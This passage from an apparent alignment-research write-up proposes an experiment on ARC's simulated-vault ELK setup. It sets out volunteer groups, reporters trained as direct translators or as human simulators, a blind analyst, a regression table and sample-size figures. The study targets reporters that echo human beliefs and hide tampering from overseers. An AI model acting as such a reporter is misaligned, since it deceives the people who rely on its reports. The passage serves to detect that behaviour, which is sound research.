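None of these studies combines a predictor whose probabilities are known, reporters of known kinds, and human answers to the same questions. An experiment with a simulated vault could include all three. The experimenters would write the simulation's rules, including the chance that a plan with property X leads to tampering, so they could calculate the correct probability of any hidden fact. At first, the predictor would be a program that does this calculation exactly, like the one in ARC's Game of Life example.

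The experiment could run as follows:

1. Teach volunteers how the vault normally works, but don't tell them what property X does.
2. Show one group the start of each video and ask for the probability of various events. Show another group whole videos drawn from the predictor's forecasts, and ask about the hidden facts.
3. Train a direct translator on the true facts from the simulation, including many cases that people get wrong.
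4. Train one human simulator on the first group's answers and another on the second group's.
5. Ask every reporter about new videos, in a separate question for each event.
6. Give the answers to an analyst who doesn't know which reporter is which, and see whether the analyst can identify them.

All the reporters should start from the same language model, receive the same internal state and answer in the same format, so that any preference for round numbers affects them all. The experimenters should also include a translator that deliberately hedges, to check that the analyst doesn't mistake it for a simulator.

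The earlier regression gives a prediction for each reporter, where b measures how closely the reporter follows the predictor and c measures how closely it follows people. For hidden facts, the human figure for each simulator should come from the group that simulator learned from.

| Reporter | Observable events | Hidden facts |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | b = 1, c = 0 | b = 1, c = 0 |
| Imitates people who have seen only the start | b = 0, c = 1 | b = 0, c = 1 |
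| Imitates people who have seen the whole video | b = 1, c = 0 | b = 0, c = 1 |

The experiment needn't be large. Suppose the random error in a reporter's log-odds has a standard deviation of 1, as does the part of people's log-odds that the predictor's log-odds don't explain. With 100 events, the standard error of c is about 0.1, so a c of 0.3 would be about three standard errors above zero. If individual volunteers' answers to the same question have a standard deviation of 25 points, averaging 25 answers per event gives a result accurate to about 5 points. Each group would then need 2,500 answers, which 125 people could give by judging 20 events each.

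The experimenters would also need many reporters of each kind, because training can turn out differently each time. Even if the analyst correctly cleared all 20 of 20 translators, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14%.

Two further rounds would bring the experiment closer to the owner's situation. In one, the experimenters would train reporters only on easy cases with human labels, so nobody would know beforehand which kind of reporter would emerge. They would then check the analyst's identifications against the simulation's records. In the other, a trained network would replace the exact program. The analyst would no longer see the correct probabilities of hidden facts and would have to rely on the predictor's videos, the volunteers' answers and whatever a probe could recover.
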